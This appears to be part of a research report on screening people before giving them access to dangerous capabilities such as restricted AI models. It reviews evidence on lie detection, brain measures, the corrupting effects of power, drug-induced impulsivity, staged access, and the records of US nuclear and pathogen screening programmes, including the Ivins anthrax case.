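The evidence is mixed on whether people behave worse when the stakes are larger. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* reports that recipients returned a smaller proportion of the investment when the sender had invested more. Glaeser and colleagues found a small effect in the other direction. In *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal, Tannenbaum and Zünd left lost wallets with people in many countries. People were more likely to return wallets containing money than wallets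 without any, perhaps because keeping a larger sum feels more like stealing.

Nobody can say with much confidence whether these results extend to the temptation of great power. Offering 200 people the chance to steal $10 million each would require $2 billion, and no ethics committee would let researchers offer them a working pathogen. Experimenters with modest budgets can create stronger temptations in poor countries, where a few hundred dollars may be worth months of income. That would be a better test of greed, but it would not test how people respond to power.

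Questionnaires and behavioural tests may miss people who would cause a catastrophe out of conviction rather than for personal gain. Someone who releases a pathogen because they believe humanity deserves to die might gain nothing from it and expect to die too. Such a person could return every dollar in a trust game, refuse to lie about a die roll and feel terrible about keeping the wrong change. Althaus and Baumann cite studies that link dark traits with support for political violence, so personality tests might identify some violent extremists. They would be least likely to identify those who are scrupulously honest in small matters and believe that mass murder is their duty.

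## What lie detectors and brain measures can show

An extremist who would never cheat at dice might still give himself away if asked directly what he planned to do. Lie detection is meant to make such questions useful even when the applicant wants to deceive. The best-known method is the polygraph, but researchers have also tried brain scans, trained observers and software that analyses what people write.

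### How a polygraph test works

A polygraph typically records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. The examiner asks yes-or-no questions and looks for changes in these measures. All of these changes can also happen when people tell the truth. The question "Did you take the money?" may frighten an innocent person, so a strong reaction to it is weak evidence of lying by itself.

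The comparison-question method is meant to get around this problem. The examiner adds questions that make nearly everyone uncomfortable, such as "Have you ever stolen a small object from your place of work?" In theory, an innocent person will worry more about these questions, because they can deny taking the money with a clear conscience. A thief will worry more about the questions on the money. If those produce the stronger reactions, the examiner suspects a lie and usually asks more questions.

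The theory behind lie detectors assumes that innocent people feel fairly calm about the accusation. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people may react as examiners expect liars to if others believe they are guilty or if they belong to a stigmatised group. In one set of 1,141 training examinations, truthful Black examinees failed significantly more often than truthful white ones. But nobody published a full report of those data, and another set of 375 tests showed no reliable difference.

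The result also depends on the interview beforehand, in which the examiner explains the questions and may try to convince the examinee that the machine will detect any lie. According to the National Research Council, the examiner often does this by asking the examinee to lie about something unimportant and then showing that the machine detected the lie. Some of these demonstrations are tricks, so the examiner may deceive the examinee before the test begins.

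### Known events and unknown ones

Police investigating a burglary can use a different method, the concealed information test. They might ask a suspect whether the burglar came in through the front entrance, the kitchen door, the bathroom window or the balcony. If he denies knowing anything but reacts most strongly to the right answer on several such questions, he is probably hiding something. The test requires a specific event with details known only to investigators and people with direct knowledge of it, so it is no use for ordinary security screening.

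An examiner screening employees has to ask about whole categories of behaviour, such as whether they have ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. An engineer who once told her husband which building she worked in may not know whether the honest answer is yes, while another who did the same may not think of it at all. The comparison questions are also about vague past misdeeds, so the two kinds of question are more alike and the contrast between them is less informative.

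When screening job applicants, the examiner also has to infer future conduct from a different kind of past conduct. For example, an agency might ask about illegal drug use to predict who will become a spy. The National Research Council found no explicit statement of a plausible theory connecting the two, let alone evidence for one.

### How accurate the polygraph is

The National Research Council based its estimates on 57 studies, 50 done in laboratories and seven using case files from police or polygraph examiners. It judged that most of the relevant research fell below the standard that the main American science funders normally require.

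The laboratory studies covered 3,099 tests, mostly of students, military trainees and other volunteers. In a typical study, some participants committed a mock crime and then lied about it. The median accuracy index was 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is not the percentage of correct verdicts, which also depends on the threshold and on how many people are lying. At thresholds that wrongly flagged about 10 percent of truthful people, the tests caught anywhere from 43 to 100 percent of liars. Accuracy was no higher in newer studies than in older ones.

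The seven field studies had a slightly higher median of 0.89, but they have a serious bias. Suppose 100 guilty suspects take the test and 60 fail. Examiners press those 60, and 30 confess. The 40 who pass are not pressed, and none confess. If researchers rely on confessions to establish who was guilty, they will find 30 guilty suspects, all of whom failed the test, and conclude that it catches every liar, when it caught only 60 percent. Examiners in the field also often know something about the case before the test, so their suspicions can influence the result.

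The Council concluded that laboratory studies overstate the polygraph's accuracy. Volunteers in these studies know exactly which staged event they are lying about, and they take the test soon afterwards under ideal conditions. Medical tests also seldom perform as well in ordinary use as in their first trials. Polygraph examiners argue that laboratory studies understate accuracy, because a real criminal has more to fear and will react more strongly. But an innocent person accused of a real crime also has more to fear, and the Council found neither a compelling theory nor clear evidence for the examiners' claim.

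Very few studies examined screening. In one mock screening experiment, examiners missed 66 percent of the guilty participants. In another experiment, the test that the US Department of Energy used to screen for espionage and sabotage did much better, with an accuracy index of 0.90. But when a truthful person failed, the examiner could look for an innocent explanation and have that person removed from the study. Nobody looked for similar explanations when liars failed, so the published false positive rate was too low.

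The only available study of real screening covered 769 applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport and found an index of 0.81. The questions were about convictions, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use. These are much easier to define than disloyalty, and an employer can check most of them in public records.

The National Research Council concluded that polygraph tests about specific events do much better than chance, but that polygraphs are almost certainly less accurate when used for screening. Trained examinees may be able to reduce that accuracy further, which is a particular concern with spies because they have the motive and resources to train.

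The common worry that psychopaths can lie without any bodily reaction has less support. In two studies of prisoners, examiners detected psychopathic inmates' lies about as well as other inmates' lies. But the studies were too limited to rule out a difference, and they again involved people who had been unable to stay out of prison.

### Confessions and deterrence

Defenders of polygraph screening also argue that it can help even if the machine isn't very accurate. Practitioners believe that some people confess rather than face the test, and that the test deters some potential spies from applying. The Council accepted that both effects are likely. It found many anecdotes about confessions but no direct scientific evidence of how useful the polygraph is.

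A polygraph may not have to work to elicit useful confessions. The National Research Council found no evidence that a polygraph produces confessions more readily than an inert machine that the examinee believes to be a polygraph. If an applicant for a restricted AI model admits to having sold stolen data, the developer has learned something important whether or not the machine works.

The method works best on people who believe it works. A security professional who has read the Council's report has little reason to confess, and the applicants who most want to misuse a capability will probably do the most research.

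A confession can also mislead the examiner. In several studies, examiners could tell that a person was lying but not which answer was the lie, though other studies had better results. An examiner might therefore question someone who has committed a serious breach about the wrong subject, and be satisfied when they admit to something trivial. The agency could count the admission as a success. The Council found that federal agencies were inconsistent about whether the polygraph should catch major violations or produce admissions of any size, and the agencies didn't collect the data needed to measure its accuracy.

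### Brain scans and electrodes

Measuring the brain seems more promising, since that is where lies come from. In a 2002 experiment by Langleben and colleagues, volunteers lay in a scanner and denied holding a playing card that the researchers had given them. On average, some brain regions were more active when the volunteers lied than when they told the truth.

A real difference between two groups' averages can be of little use for judging one person. Suppose 100 liars and 100 truthful people have their brains scanned, and the liars' average activity in some region is half a standard deviation higher. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 such experiments, so a journal would publish it. But if an examiner called everyone above the midpoint between the two averages a liar, and everyone else truthful, only about 60 percent of the verdicts would be correct.

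Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The recording tends to show a characteristic wave about a third of a second after someone recognises a meaningful item among unimportant ones. In *The Truth Will Out* (1991), Farwell and Donchin used this wave to detect whether volunteers knew the details of a mock espionage mission. Like other concealed information tests, this one is limited as a screening tool because the examiner must already know what the guilty person knows.

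In 2003 the National Research Council thought that brain measures had good potential in theory, but none had outperformed the polygraph. It couldn't tell whether detecting lies from the brain in real time would ever be practical. Later experiments have used better equipment, but most still ask volunteers to tell assigned lies. These volunteers aren't deceiving the researchers, and they may feel none of the guilt or fear of a real liar.

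Testers could instead use a brain measure to look for a dangerous character. In *Neuroprediction of Future Rearrest* (2013), Aharoni and colleagues scanned male prisoners before release, during a task that required holding back an impulsive response. Those with less activity in a region involved in self-control were more likely to be arrested again. The study is valuable because, unusually, it tracked people's later conduct. But using this measure to screen for catastrophic misuse could make things worse, because it would tend to pass the callous but self-controlled people whom Althaus and Baumann consider most dangerous.

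Some researchers compare prisoners with volunteers from outside, but prisoners are more likely to have had head injuries or used drugs heavily, and prison itself may affect them. A computer trained to tell the two groups apart might learn to recognise these differences instead of malevolence. It could score very well in the study but still pass a sadist with a good job and no criminal record.

### Judging lies without a machine

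Many institutions rely on interviewers to notice when applicants lie. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), the largest review of this ability, combined research in which 24,483 people judged the honesty of 4,435 others. The judges correctly identified 47 percent of lies and 61 percent of truths, or 54 percent on average, where guessing would give 50 percent.

People made these judgments about strangers after brief encounters, without training or special aids, so the results don't show how well a manager can judge someone after working with them for years. People judged somewhat more accurately when they could hear the liar than when they could only see them.

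The review also found that people look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed. Bond and DePaulo suggest that judges expect a liar to look tormented, and an honest person with a lot at stake can look tormented too. An applicant desperate for one of the enhancement laboratory's places could easily look this way. Another review, *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent. This puts a nervous, inarticulate applicant at a disadvantage and may help a smooth liar. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo, in which people believed liars who seemed credible more often than truthful people who didn't.

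Experience seems to help very little. A 2006 review found no difference in accuracy between people trained in fields such as law enforcement and everyone else, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal programmes.

### Behaviour detection at airports

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tried to detect dangerous people by having officers watch passengers in security queues for signs of stress, fear or deception, usually for less than 30 seconds each. Officers added up points for these signs. Passengers with enough points were questioned and searched, and those with even more were referred to a police officer. By 2012 the programme had about 3,000 of these officers at 176 airports and had cost about $900 million since 2007.

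GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) examined two years of records from 49 airports. Officers selected about 61,000 passengers for extra screening and referred about 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365, or about 0.6 percent of the passengers selected. The recorded reasons for arrest included outstanding warrants, suspected drugs and undeclared currency. TSA officials said that 50 to 60 cases had gone to other agencies to check for links with terrorism, but they rarely if ever learned the results.

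This offers almost no evidence that the officers could recognise a terrorist, though it doesn't prove that they missed any, since there may have been none to find. Some officers made no referrals in two years, while others made as many as 26 per 160 hours of work. Most of the officers GAO interviewed agreed that colleagues could interpret certain signs differently.

The Department of Homeland Security commissioned a study, published in 2011, that supported the programme but relied on an unfair comparison. It found that officers were between 4 and 52 times as likely to identify a high-risk passenger as random selection was, depending on the definition of high risk. Passengers selected for their behaviour already had enough points for a search, so they needed only a few more to be referred to a police officer, who might then discover an old warrant. Those selected at random started with few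 points or none and had to reach the same total. The officers also knew which passengers had been selected at random and may have searched them less carefully.

The department rejected GAO's recommendation to limit funding and called parts of its analysis misleading. The programme later adopted a revised list of 36 signs, and GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found no valid evidence for 28 of them.

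GAO did mention more promising research on interviews, in which unexpected questions helped reveal liars. An AI developer could try this cheaply by asking applicants about details of their project that a genuine researcher would know but an impostor might not have thought to invent.

### Software that reads for lies

Computers can detect some lies in writing that people miss. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) asked 986 people to describe something they planned to do the following weekend, then to write a false description of a plan they didn't have. Participants were offered a £2 bonus if a reader believed the false description. After removing unsuitable answers, the researchers had 1,536 statements. They trained a language model to detect lies using 80 percent of the statements and tested it on the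 rest, repeating the process until they had tested it on every statement.

The software classified 67 percent of statements correctly, compared with 46 percent for human readers. It caught most of the lies, but it also misclassified 47 percent of the true statements as lies.

The table compares this result with the figures for unaided people and for the Energy Department's polygraph test. The last column assumes that 1 person in 1,000 is lying.

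| Method | Liars flagged | Truthful people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided people (Bond and DePaulo) | 47% | 39% | about 1 in 830 |
| Software (von Schenk and colleagues) | 81% | 47% | about 1 in 580 |
| Polygraph in mock screening (National Research Council) | 85% | 22% | about 1 in 260 |

The three methods were tested on different kinds of lies, and bias in the polygraph study makes its figures look better than they should. Still, none of the methods comes close to justifying a refusal by itself.

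Software may also change how readily people make accusations. Without it, readers in the experiment called 19 percent of statements lies, although they knew that half were. When von Schenk and colleagues gave every reader the software's result, readers agreed with 40 percent of its lie classifications. Readers who had chosen to pay for the result agreed with 85 percent. An admissions officer who chooses to use such software might be similarly willing to act on its result, and the applicant would have no easy way to prove it wrong.

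There is little reason to expect this software to work on applications for dangerous capabilities. It was trained on short accounts of weekend plans, written in January 2022, before so many people used chatbots to polish their writing. General-purpose AI models aren't an obvious replacement. In 2025, Markowitz and Levine had such models judge recordings of people who were lying or telling the truth, and how often the models judged someone to be lying varied greatly with the setting. A developer would need to test any lie-detecting software on its own applicants, but would rarely find out which of them had lied.

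### Applicants who mean what they say

Even a perfect lie detector would miss people who decide to misuse a model only after they are tested. If an AI developer asked each of its million applicants whether they intended to misuse the model, and 10 eventually would, perhaps 3 of them would already have a plan. The detector would catch those 3. The other 7 would pass because they would think of it only later, after losing a job, falling into debt or joining a violent movement.

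Asking people whether they would ever misuse the model doesn't solve the problem, because the other 7 can sincerely say no. People have no special knowledge of how they will act in the future. Many would promise to behave well with Glaucon's ring, and believe it. The researchers in the weekend experiment likewise counted a plan as true if the writer claimed to mean it, and didn't check whether people carried out their plans.

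The developer could repeat the test every year and withdraw access from anyone who had formed a bad intention, if they hadn't already acted on it. Repeating a real test would also produce more false accusations. If each test wrongly flagged 5 percent of harmless users, and the errors were independent, about 40 percent of harmless users would fail at least once in ten years. The enhancement laboratory would gain much less from repeating the test, because it could hardly reverse the treatment.

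## Whether people who pass stay trustworthy once they have power

A person who passes a screen honestly may later become untrustworthy because of debt or anger, or because of the power that passing brings. The screen tests people before they get that power, but it has to predict how they will act once they have it. An enhanced person will also have a different brain from the one that was tested. Security agencies have faced a similar problem with insiders who were loyal when they got their clearance and betrayed that trust later.

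### Giving people real power over others

Many experiments on power give participants little actual power. Participants instead write about a time when they felt powerful or play a manager, and they may guess from either task what the researchers expect. Sturm and Antonakis (2015), in *Interpersonal Power*, criticise this kind of research and recommend giving people real power with real consequences.

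Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, did so with business students in Switzerland. They measured power by how many people a leader can affect and how many options the leader has. In their first experiment, 162 randomly chosen leaders each made one anonymous decision about pay for themselves and for either one or three followers in the same room. A leader could keep the default split, share more evenly at a small personal cost, or take an extra $2.80 while the followers lost $3.36 between them. Some leaders had a fourth option that tripled both the gain and the loss.

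A leader with one follower and three options had an estimated 39 percent chance of choosing selfishly. The chance was 61 percent with three followers and three options, 59 percent with one follower and four options, and 78 percent with three followers and four options.

The second experiment bears more directly on screening, because the researchers measured the students' honesty seven weeks beforehand. They used a personality questionnaire that covers honesty-humility, the trait that best predicts cheating in dice games. Just before the experiment, they asked the students which option a responsible leader should choose. About 3 percent picked the selfish one, and the researchers told everyone this result.

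The 168 leaders then each made 15 decisions in three stages of five. In the first stage, each leader had one follower and three options: 100 points ($2) for the leader and 70 for the follower, 90 each, or 150 and 10. For 96 leaders, nothing changed after that. The other 72, chosen at random, got two more followers in the second stage. In the third stage, they also got a new option that paid the leader 250 points and left each follower with 10.

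The table gives the researchers' estimates of how many leaders chose selfishly in none or all of the five decisions in each stage.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power increased: never selfish | 40% | 34% | 22% |
| Power increased: always selfish | 20% | 25% | 39% |
| Power unchanged: never selfish | 50% | 51% | 49% |
| Power unchanged: always selfish | 14% | 13% | 15% |

Most of these leaders had said that a responsible leader wouldn't choose selfishly. Among those who said this, 47 percent of the leaders whose power stayed the same avoided selfish choices throughout the last two stages, compared with 19 percent of the leaders who gained power.

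Honest students behaved better at the start, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty weakened the effect of gaining power, and they concluded that it didn't shield leaders from corruption. Still, honest leaders were somewhat less selfish than others in the last stage (the correlation between honesty and selfish choices was −0.22), and the study was too small to rule out partial protection. By a rough calculation from its figures, the effect of power could have been up to about 30 percent smaller for someone one standard deviation more honest than average.

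Conduct in the first stage predicted conduct in the third much better than the questionnaire did, with a correlation of 0.79. That is weaker support than it seems for testing applicants by giving them a little power first. The figure includes leaders whose situation never changed, and a correlation can stay high even if everyone gets worse, because it measures only whether people keep roughly the same order. Suppose an institution had promoted only leaders who made no selfish choices in the first stage. Of every 100 leaders who gained power, 40 would have qualified. Only 22 of the 100 made no selfish choices in the third stage, so at least 18 of those 40, or 45 percent, must have made at least one in that stage.

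The experiment also found that gaining power had a larger effect on leaders with high testosterone. *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests* (Dolan, 2018) describes a separate study with similar findings. This is very little evidence for screening people by testosterone, though the idea may appeal because a hormone is hard to fake. Most of the people excluded by a single cut-off would also be men, since the men in the Swiss sample had on average more than five times as much testosterone as the women.

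### Whether power corrupts or reveals

These results could mean that power changes people, or that it leaves their character the same but removes their reasons for behaving well, as the ring of invisibility did for Gyges in Plato's story.

*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) gives the best-known evidence for the second reading. The researchers measured moral identity, which is how much being generous, caring and so on matters to a person. The participants were 173 working adults and 102 undergraduates, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*. Some wrote about a time they had felt powerful, and others about an ordinary day. The undergraduates then shared a pool of 500 points with other people, and each could take up to ten. Taking more improved a student's odds of winning a $100 lottery but could harm the group.

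In one study, feeling powerful made people with a weak moral identity more selfish and people with a strong one less selfish. If the same experience affects people in opposite ways, the difference must come from how they already differed. However, the undergraduates in the study only remembered having power, a method Sturm and Antonakis distrust, and the study seems to have had no direct replication. Applicants could also easily fake a strong moral identity.

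The later evidence is mixed. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, in *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019), used the Swiss payoff game with 177 new leaders. Having more options again made leaders more selfish. Having more followers made them reason less from principle about moral dilemmas, which is some evidence that power changes how people think outside the situation where they hold it. But having more options had the clearer effect on behaviour, and it didn't work by changing the leaders' moral reasoning. *Powerful People And Moral Decisions*, in Science Trends, reports other research on four styles of moral thinking that found no corrupting effect.

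Bendahan and colleagues cited a 2012 paper by Piff and colleagues as evidence that high-status people behave less ethically. *Social Status and Unethical Behavior* reports two replications of that paper's field studies, with methods registered in advance, and neither found the effect. Being rich isn't the same as having power over others, though, so the failed replications don't undermine the Swiss results.

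Bendahan and colleagues understate how well the Swiss results fit the view that power reveals character. The clearest increase in selfishness came in the third stage, when the new option raised the gain from a selfish choice from $1 to $3. A leader who would always have chosen selfishly for $3 but never for $1 would seem to have been corrupted by power without having changed. The second stage has a similar problem. With three followers, each lost 20 points instead of 60 when the leader chose selfishly, so leaders may have felt that they were doing less harm, as Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge. A better experiment would take the extra power away at the end. Leaders who had only responded to a bigger temptation should return to their earlier behaviour, while leaders whom power had changed should remain more selfish than before.

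All of these experiments were also too brief to show the kind of corruption people fear in dictators, which may take years of flattery and impunity to develop. Even if power reveals people's existing character within the first hour, it could easily corrupt them over the next decade.

Suppose 100 people pass a screen. If power reveals the character people already had, perhaps 5 of them would always have abused it, and a test with a realistic enough temptation could have exposed them in advance. The institution should invest in better tests. If power corrupts people, and each of the 100 has a 2 percent chance of starting to abuse it in any year, about 18 will have done so after ten years, and no test at the start could have identified them. The institution would have to check people repeatedly and limit how much power any of them holds.

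An institution that doesn't know which reading is right should probably spend more on checks and limits. These measures reduce harm both from people who were bad all along and from people who became bad, while a better entrance test helps only with the first group.

### When a drug changes self-control

Power affects people through their circumstances, but an enhancement would act directly on the brain. Some drugs already change patients' self-control as a side effect. People with Parkinson's disease gradually lose brain cells that make dopamine, which they need for normal movement. Many take dopamine agonists, drugs that mimic dopamine. These drugs also act on the brain's reward system, and some patients begin to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively, which doctors call impulse control disorders.

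Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published DOMINION, the largest early study of the problem, in 2010. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* reports that the study covered 3,090 patients, randomly selected during scheduled visits to specialist clinics in the United States and Canada. Interviewers asked about all four behaviours. Penn Medicine reports that 17.1 percent of patients taking dopamine agonists had at least one impulse control disorder, compared with 6.9 percent of the others.

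Doctors rather than researchers had decided who took the drugs, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But later studies suggest that those differences probably don't explain the whole gap. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found a similar gap among 470 patients in Luxembourg, with rates of 15.4 percent among those taking the drugs and 6.9 percent among those who weren't. They also followed 156 patients for two years, and the problem became more common among those taking the drugs. In a Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, higher doses carried a higher risk. Claassen, Kanoff and Wylie (2013), in *Dopamine Agonists and Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease*, note clinical reports that the behaviour goes away when patients stop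 the drug or take less of it.

The patients in these studies were being treated for a disease that damages the dopamine system. The studies show that a drug can change a person's self-control, but they give no rate for healthy people taking a cognitive enhancement. Even among patients, *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists* (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021) reports rates of these disorders ranging from 2.6 to 34.8 percent. An enhancement might have no such effect, or might even improve self-control, although that would make someone callous enough to want to do harm more dangerous.

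Compulsive gambling is also very different from releasing a pathogen, but a gambler with debts has a motive to sell access to a restricted model. Martins and colleagues note that these disorders can lead to legal and criminal problems. A test of honesty or self-control taken before treatment would have described such a patient accurately at the time but been out of date a year later.

The Spanish study offers slight evidence that screening could help a little. Patients with these disorders were more likely to have had an impulsive personality before they fell ill, or a history of similar problems. The enhancement laboratory could treat either as a reason for caution. But this was only a tendency, so screening would miss some of the people the drug would affect.

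### Staged access and retesting

Both lines of evidence suggest giving people power in steps. An AI developer could start an approved user on a weaker model, or on the full model with tight limits, and relax the limits as the user builds a track record. Socrates proposed much the same thing when he said future rulers should first spend fifteen years in lesser offices.

The enhancement laboratory should start with a reversible enhancement. If a short-acting drug and a permanent genetic change could produce the same improvement, it would give the drug first and compare each recipient's results with their earlier ones. It could also ask the people they live with about changes in their behavior, since someone losing self-control may not notice or admit it. The Luxembourg results suggest that one check soon after treatment would not be enough, because the problem became more common over two years.

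Even a treatment that the laboratory can stop is only partly reversible. In *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, patients who had stopped taking dopamine agonists reported most of the compulsive behaviours less often than patients still taking them. But any gambling debts would remain after a patient stopped the drug. Stopping an enhancement also wouldn't erase what a person had learned or built while enhanced, and someone who had become much more intelligent might refuse to go back.

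Another problem with retesting enhanced people is that, if the treatment worked, they are now better at working out what the examiner wants to hear. Records of what they did and reports from those around them should therefore count for more than another questionnaire.

People should also be retested after each increase in power, because good conduct at one level is limited evidence of how they will behave at the next. In the Swiss experiment, almost half of the leaders who behaved perfectly with a little power did not do so when they had more.

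### The patient deceiver

Even that result makes staged access look better than it is. Bendahan and colleagues assigned extra power at random, so leaders gained nothing by behaving well early on. If people earn promotion by behaving well, someone who wants to reach the final stage badly enough will behave well at every stage before it.

Suppose 100 would-be misusers enter a programme with three trial stages before full access. Sixty are impulsive, and each stage catches half of those who remain. The other 40 are patient deceivers, and no stage catches any of them. Full access therefore goes to 7 or 8 impulsive misusers and all 40 patient deceivers. The programme has stopped more than half of the misusers, which is worth doing, but patient deceivers now make up about 84 percent of the misusers who get through, up from 40 percent at the start.

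Granting power in smaller steps could tempt a deceiver to misuse it early, but it would take many steps. Suppose a deceiver who behaves well has a 90 percent chance of reaching the next stage, and loses all further access if he misuses what he has now. He does better by waiting whenever the next stage is worth more than about 1.11 times (1/0.9) as much to him as the present one. To tempt him to act early, each stage could offer at most about 11 percent more than the last, so reaching 100 times the original power would take about 44 stages. In a programme with three stages, each ten times as powerful as the one before, he does better by waiting until the last.

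Delay has some value because a deceiver who must do years of honest work may lose interest, get caught for something else or change his mind. Testers can also present some temptations without revealing that they are tests, so he can't be sure which opportunities are real.

A better remedy is never to give anyone power that others can't take back, so that there is no last stage. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can withdraw access at any time, so a deceiver who waits may never reach a point when nobody can stop him. A laboratory can't take back a permanent enhancement, so it would have to base its final decision on how the recipient behaved during the trial stages, when a patient deceiver would also have behaved well.

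## What the records of existing screening programmes show

American government agencies have decided for decades who may handle nuclear weapons and state secrets, and since 2003 they have also screened everyone who works with the most dangerous pathogens. They record whom they refuse and whom they later remove. These records cover real access to dangerous things, which laboratory games cannot offer, but they omit much of the information needed to judge the screening.

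### Nuclear weapons

The US military's Personnel Reliability Program covers people who guard, maintain or could launch nuclear weapons. A manual, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), sets out the procedures, which work roughly like this:

1. Officials designate each post as "critical" or "controlled" and keep the number of posts to the minimum.
2. Investigators check the candidate's background, and medical staff review the candidate's health records.
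3. A certifying official, often the unit's commander, considers the results, interviews the candidate and decides.
4. Once certified, people must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. The manual's text on this duty appears in Missile Defense Brief's *Finding Quality Veterans for Post* (2024).
5. If the certifying official decides that someone no longer meets the standard, that person comes off nuclear duties and gets written reasons within 15 days. According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), a reviewing official then examines the decision and may ask doctors, personnel officers or the person concerned for an explanation.

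The Department of Energy, which builds nuclear weapons, has a similar scheme. Its *Human Reliability Program* (2004) merged two older programmes, one of which had required every year a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a security review.

The military programme covered almost 119,000 people in 1977, and Defense Department figures show that 4,973 of them, or 4.2 percent, permanently lost their certification that year.

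| Reason for removal in 1977 | People |
|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 1,365 |
| A physical, mental or character problem | 1,289 |
| Contempt for the law or for authority | 885 |
| Negligence or delinquency | 828 |
| Court-martial or civil conviction | 350 |
| Alcohol abuse | 256 |

Through the 1980s, roughly 3 to 5 percent of certified personnel were removed each year, all of whom had passed the entrance screen. At that rate, about a third of those certified in any year would lose their certification within ten years if they stayed in their posts. These figures are old and come from a much larger nuclear force with a serious drug problem, so today's rate may be quite different. A U.S. Air Force instruction requires commands to compile certification and decertification statistics every year, so somebody could track the trend.

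The removals are harder to interpret. The programme mostly removes people who drink, take drugs, fall ill or ignore orders. Keeping such people away from nuclear weapons is sensible, because an accident could be as bad as a crime. But none of the official reasons for removal is sabotage or disloyalty, and a calm, sober officer with a secret grievance would look very reliable by these standards. Some of the people removed may also have wanted to leave, since guarding a missile field in winter is dull and admitting to drug use was one way out.

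The duty to report colleagues has failed badly at least twice. In 2014 the Air Force suspended 92 missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, nearly half of the base's launch crews, for cheating on proficiency tests or knowing about it. All 92 officers were certified as reliable and had a duty to report the others, but investigators discovered the cheating by accident during a separate drug case. At another missile base, F.E. Warren in Wyoming, the Air Force disciplined 14 airmen after some missile guards had taken LSD off duty in 2015 and 2016. The military's standard drug test no longer covered LSD, and the airmen were caught because of a slip on social media.

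Peer reporting is useless when all the peers are involved in the misuse. It works better when only one person is, provided the others dislike what they see and expect their superiors to act on it.

No one in the programme has ever set off a nuclear weapon without authority, but this is not strong evidence that screening works. The military also forbids anyone to be alone with a weapon and locks many weapons with codes. Those protections might have prevented an unauthorised detonation even if the screening had missed every saboteur.

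### Dangerous pathogens

The screening for access to pathogens is much lighter. The US government keeps a list of "select agents", microbes and toxins such as anthrax and ricin that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005) explains that a 2002 law forbids laboratories to give anyone access to these agents without federal approval.

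Before that approval, an FBI unit carries out a security risk assessment, which is only an electronic records check to see whether the law bars the applicant, for example because of a serious criminal conviction. Nobody interviews the applicant or calls former colleagues. An approval lasts three years.

The 2024 annual report of the Federal Select Agent Program, which runs the scheme, gives these figures:

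- 8,902 people had approval at the end of the year.
- The programme granted 4,210 approvals during the year, including renewals and approvals for people who work at more than one laboratory.
- The FBI's check barred 18 people. Seven were in the country unlawfully and six had a serious criminal conviction. Three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment, and a court or other authority had ruled that one was mentally unfit.
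- Four of the 18 appealed, and all four lost.

That is about one refusal for every 234 approvals, and the number refused stayed between 10 and 30 a year from 2015 to 2023. None of the grounds for refusal in 2024 has much to do with wanting to spread a disease. Lacking immigration papers, for example, doesn't make a person especially likely to want to do so. The check is cheap, and it is fair in the sense that everyone faces the same short list of rules, but it tests trustworthiness only loosely.

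The programme also counts security problems afterwards. In 2024 it notified the FBI of 14, including nine losses of select agents. The laboratory later found the missing material in one of these nine cases. The other eight resulted from record-keeping errors, such as staff using up or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. Such errors would presumably make it easier for an insider to steal a sample unnoticed.

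### What was on record about Bruce Ivins

In 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and politicians in the United States. Twenty-two people became infected and five died, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Amerithrax Case*. The FBI eventually identified the sender as Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory. He killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him.

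A federal judge then authorised a panel of nine experts, mostly psychiatrists, to study Ivins's mental health and what it could teach about preventing such attacks. The panel read the investigators' files and psychiatric records that a court had sealed. It concluded in a 2011 report that Ivins had been psychologically disposed to carry out the attacks and should never have had a clearance to work with anthrax.

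A great deal was on record about Ivins, who had shown signs of instability for decades. He was obsessed with a college sorority and had broken into its houses. A counsellor who treated him in 2000 later said that he had told her about a plan to poison a young woman and that she had reported it. The police did nothing, she said, because she could not name the woman, and Ivins went on working with anthrax.

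Several people each knew part of this story. His therapists knew about his violent thoughts, but they didn't decide who entered the laboratory. His colleagues knew him as a funny man who juggled and played the organ in church. The Army relied largely on what he disclosed about himself. According to The Washington Times (2011), the panel found that he left his mental illness off his medical forms and that officials did not follow up on his troubling behaviour. Good Morning America's *2001 Anthrax Attacks Preventable* quotes the panel as concluding that information about his disqualifying behaviour was "accessible to personnel had it been pursued".

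So the Army's problem was more that nobody asked for his psychiatric records than that it lacked a clever test. An employer can refuse access to anyone who won't let it read their psychiatric records. By the time investigators wanted his, they needed a court order.

The FBI's newer security risk assessment would probably not have stopped Ivins either. He kept working with anthrax for several years after the assessments began in 2003, which he could not lawfully have done without passing one. He had no conviction, and no court had ruled on his sanity.

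#### Doubts about the case

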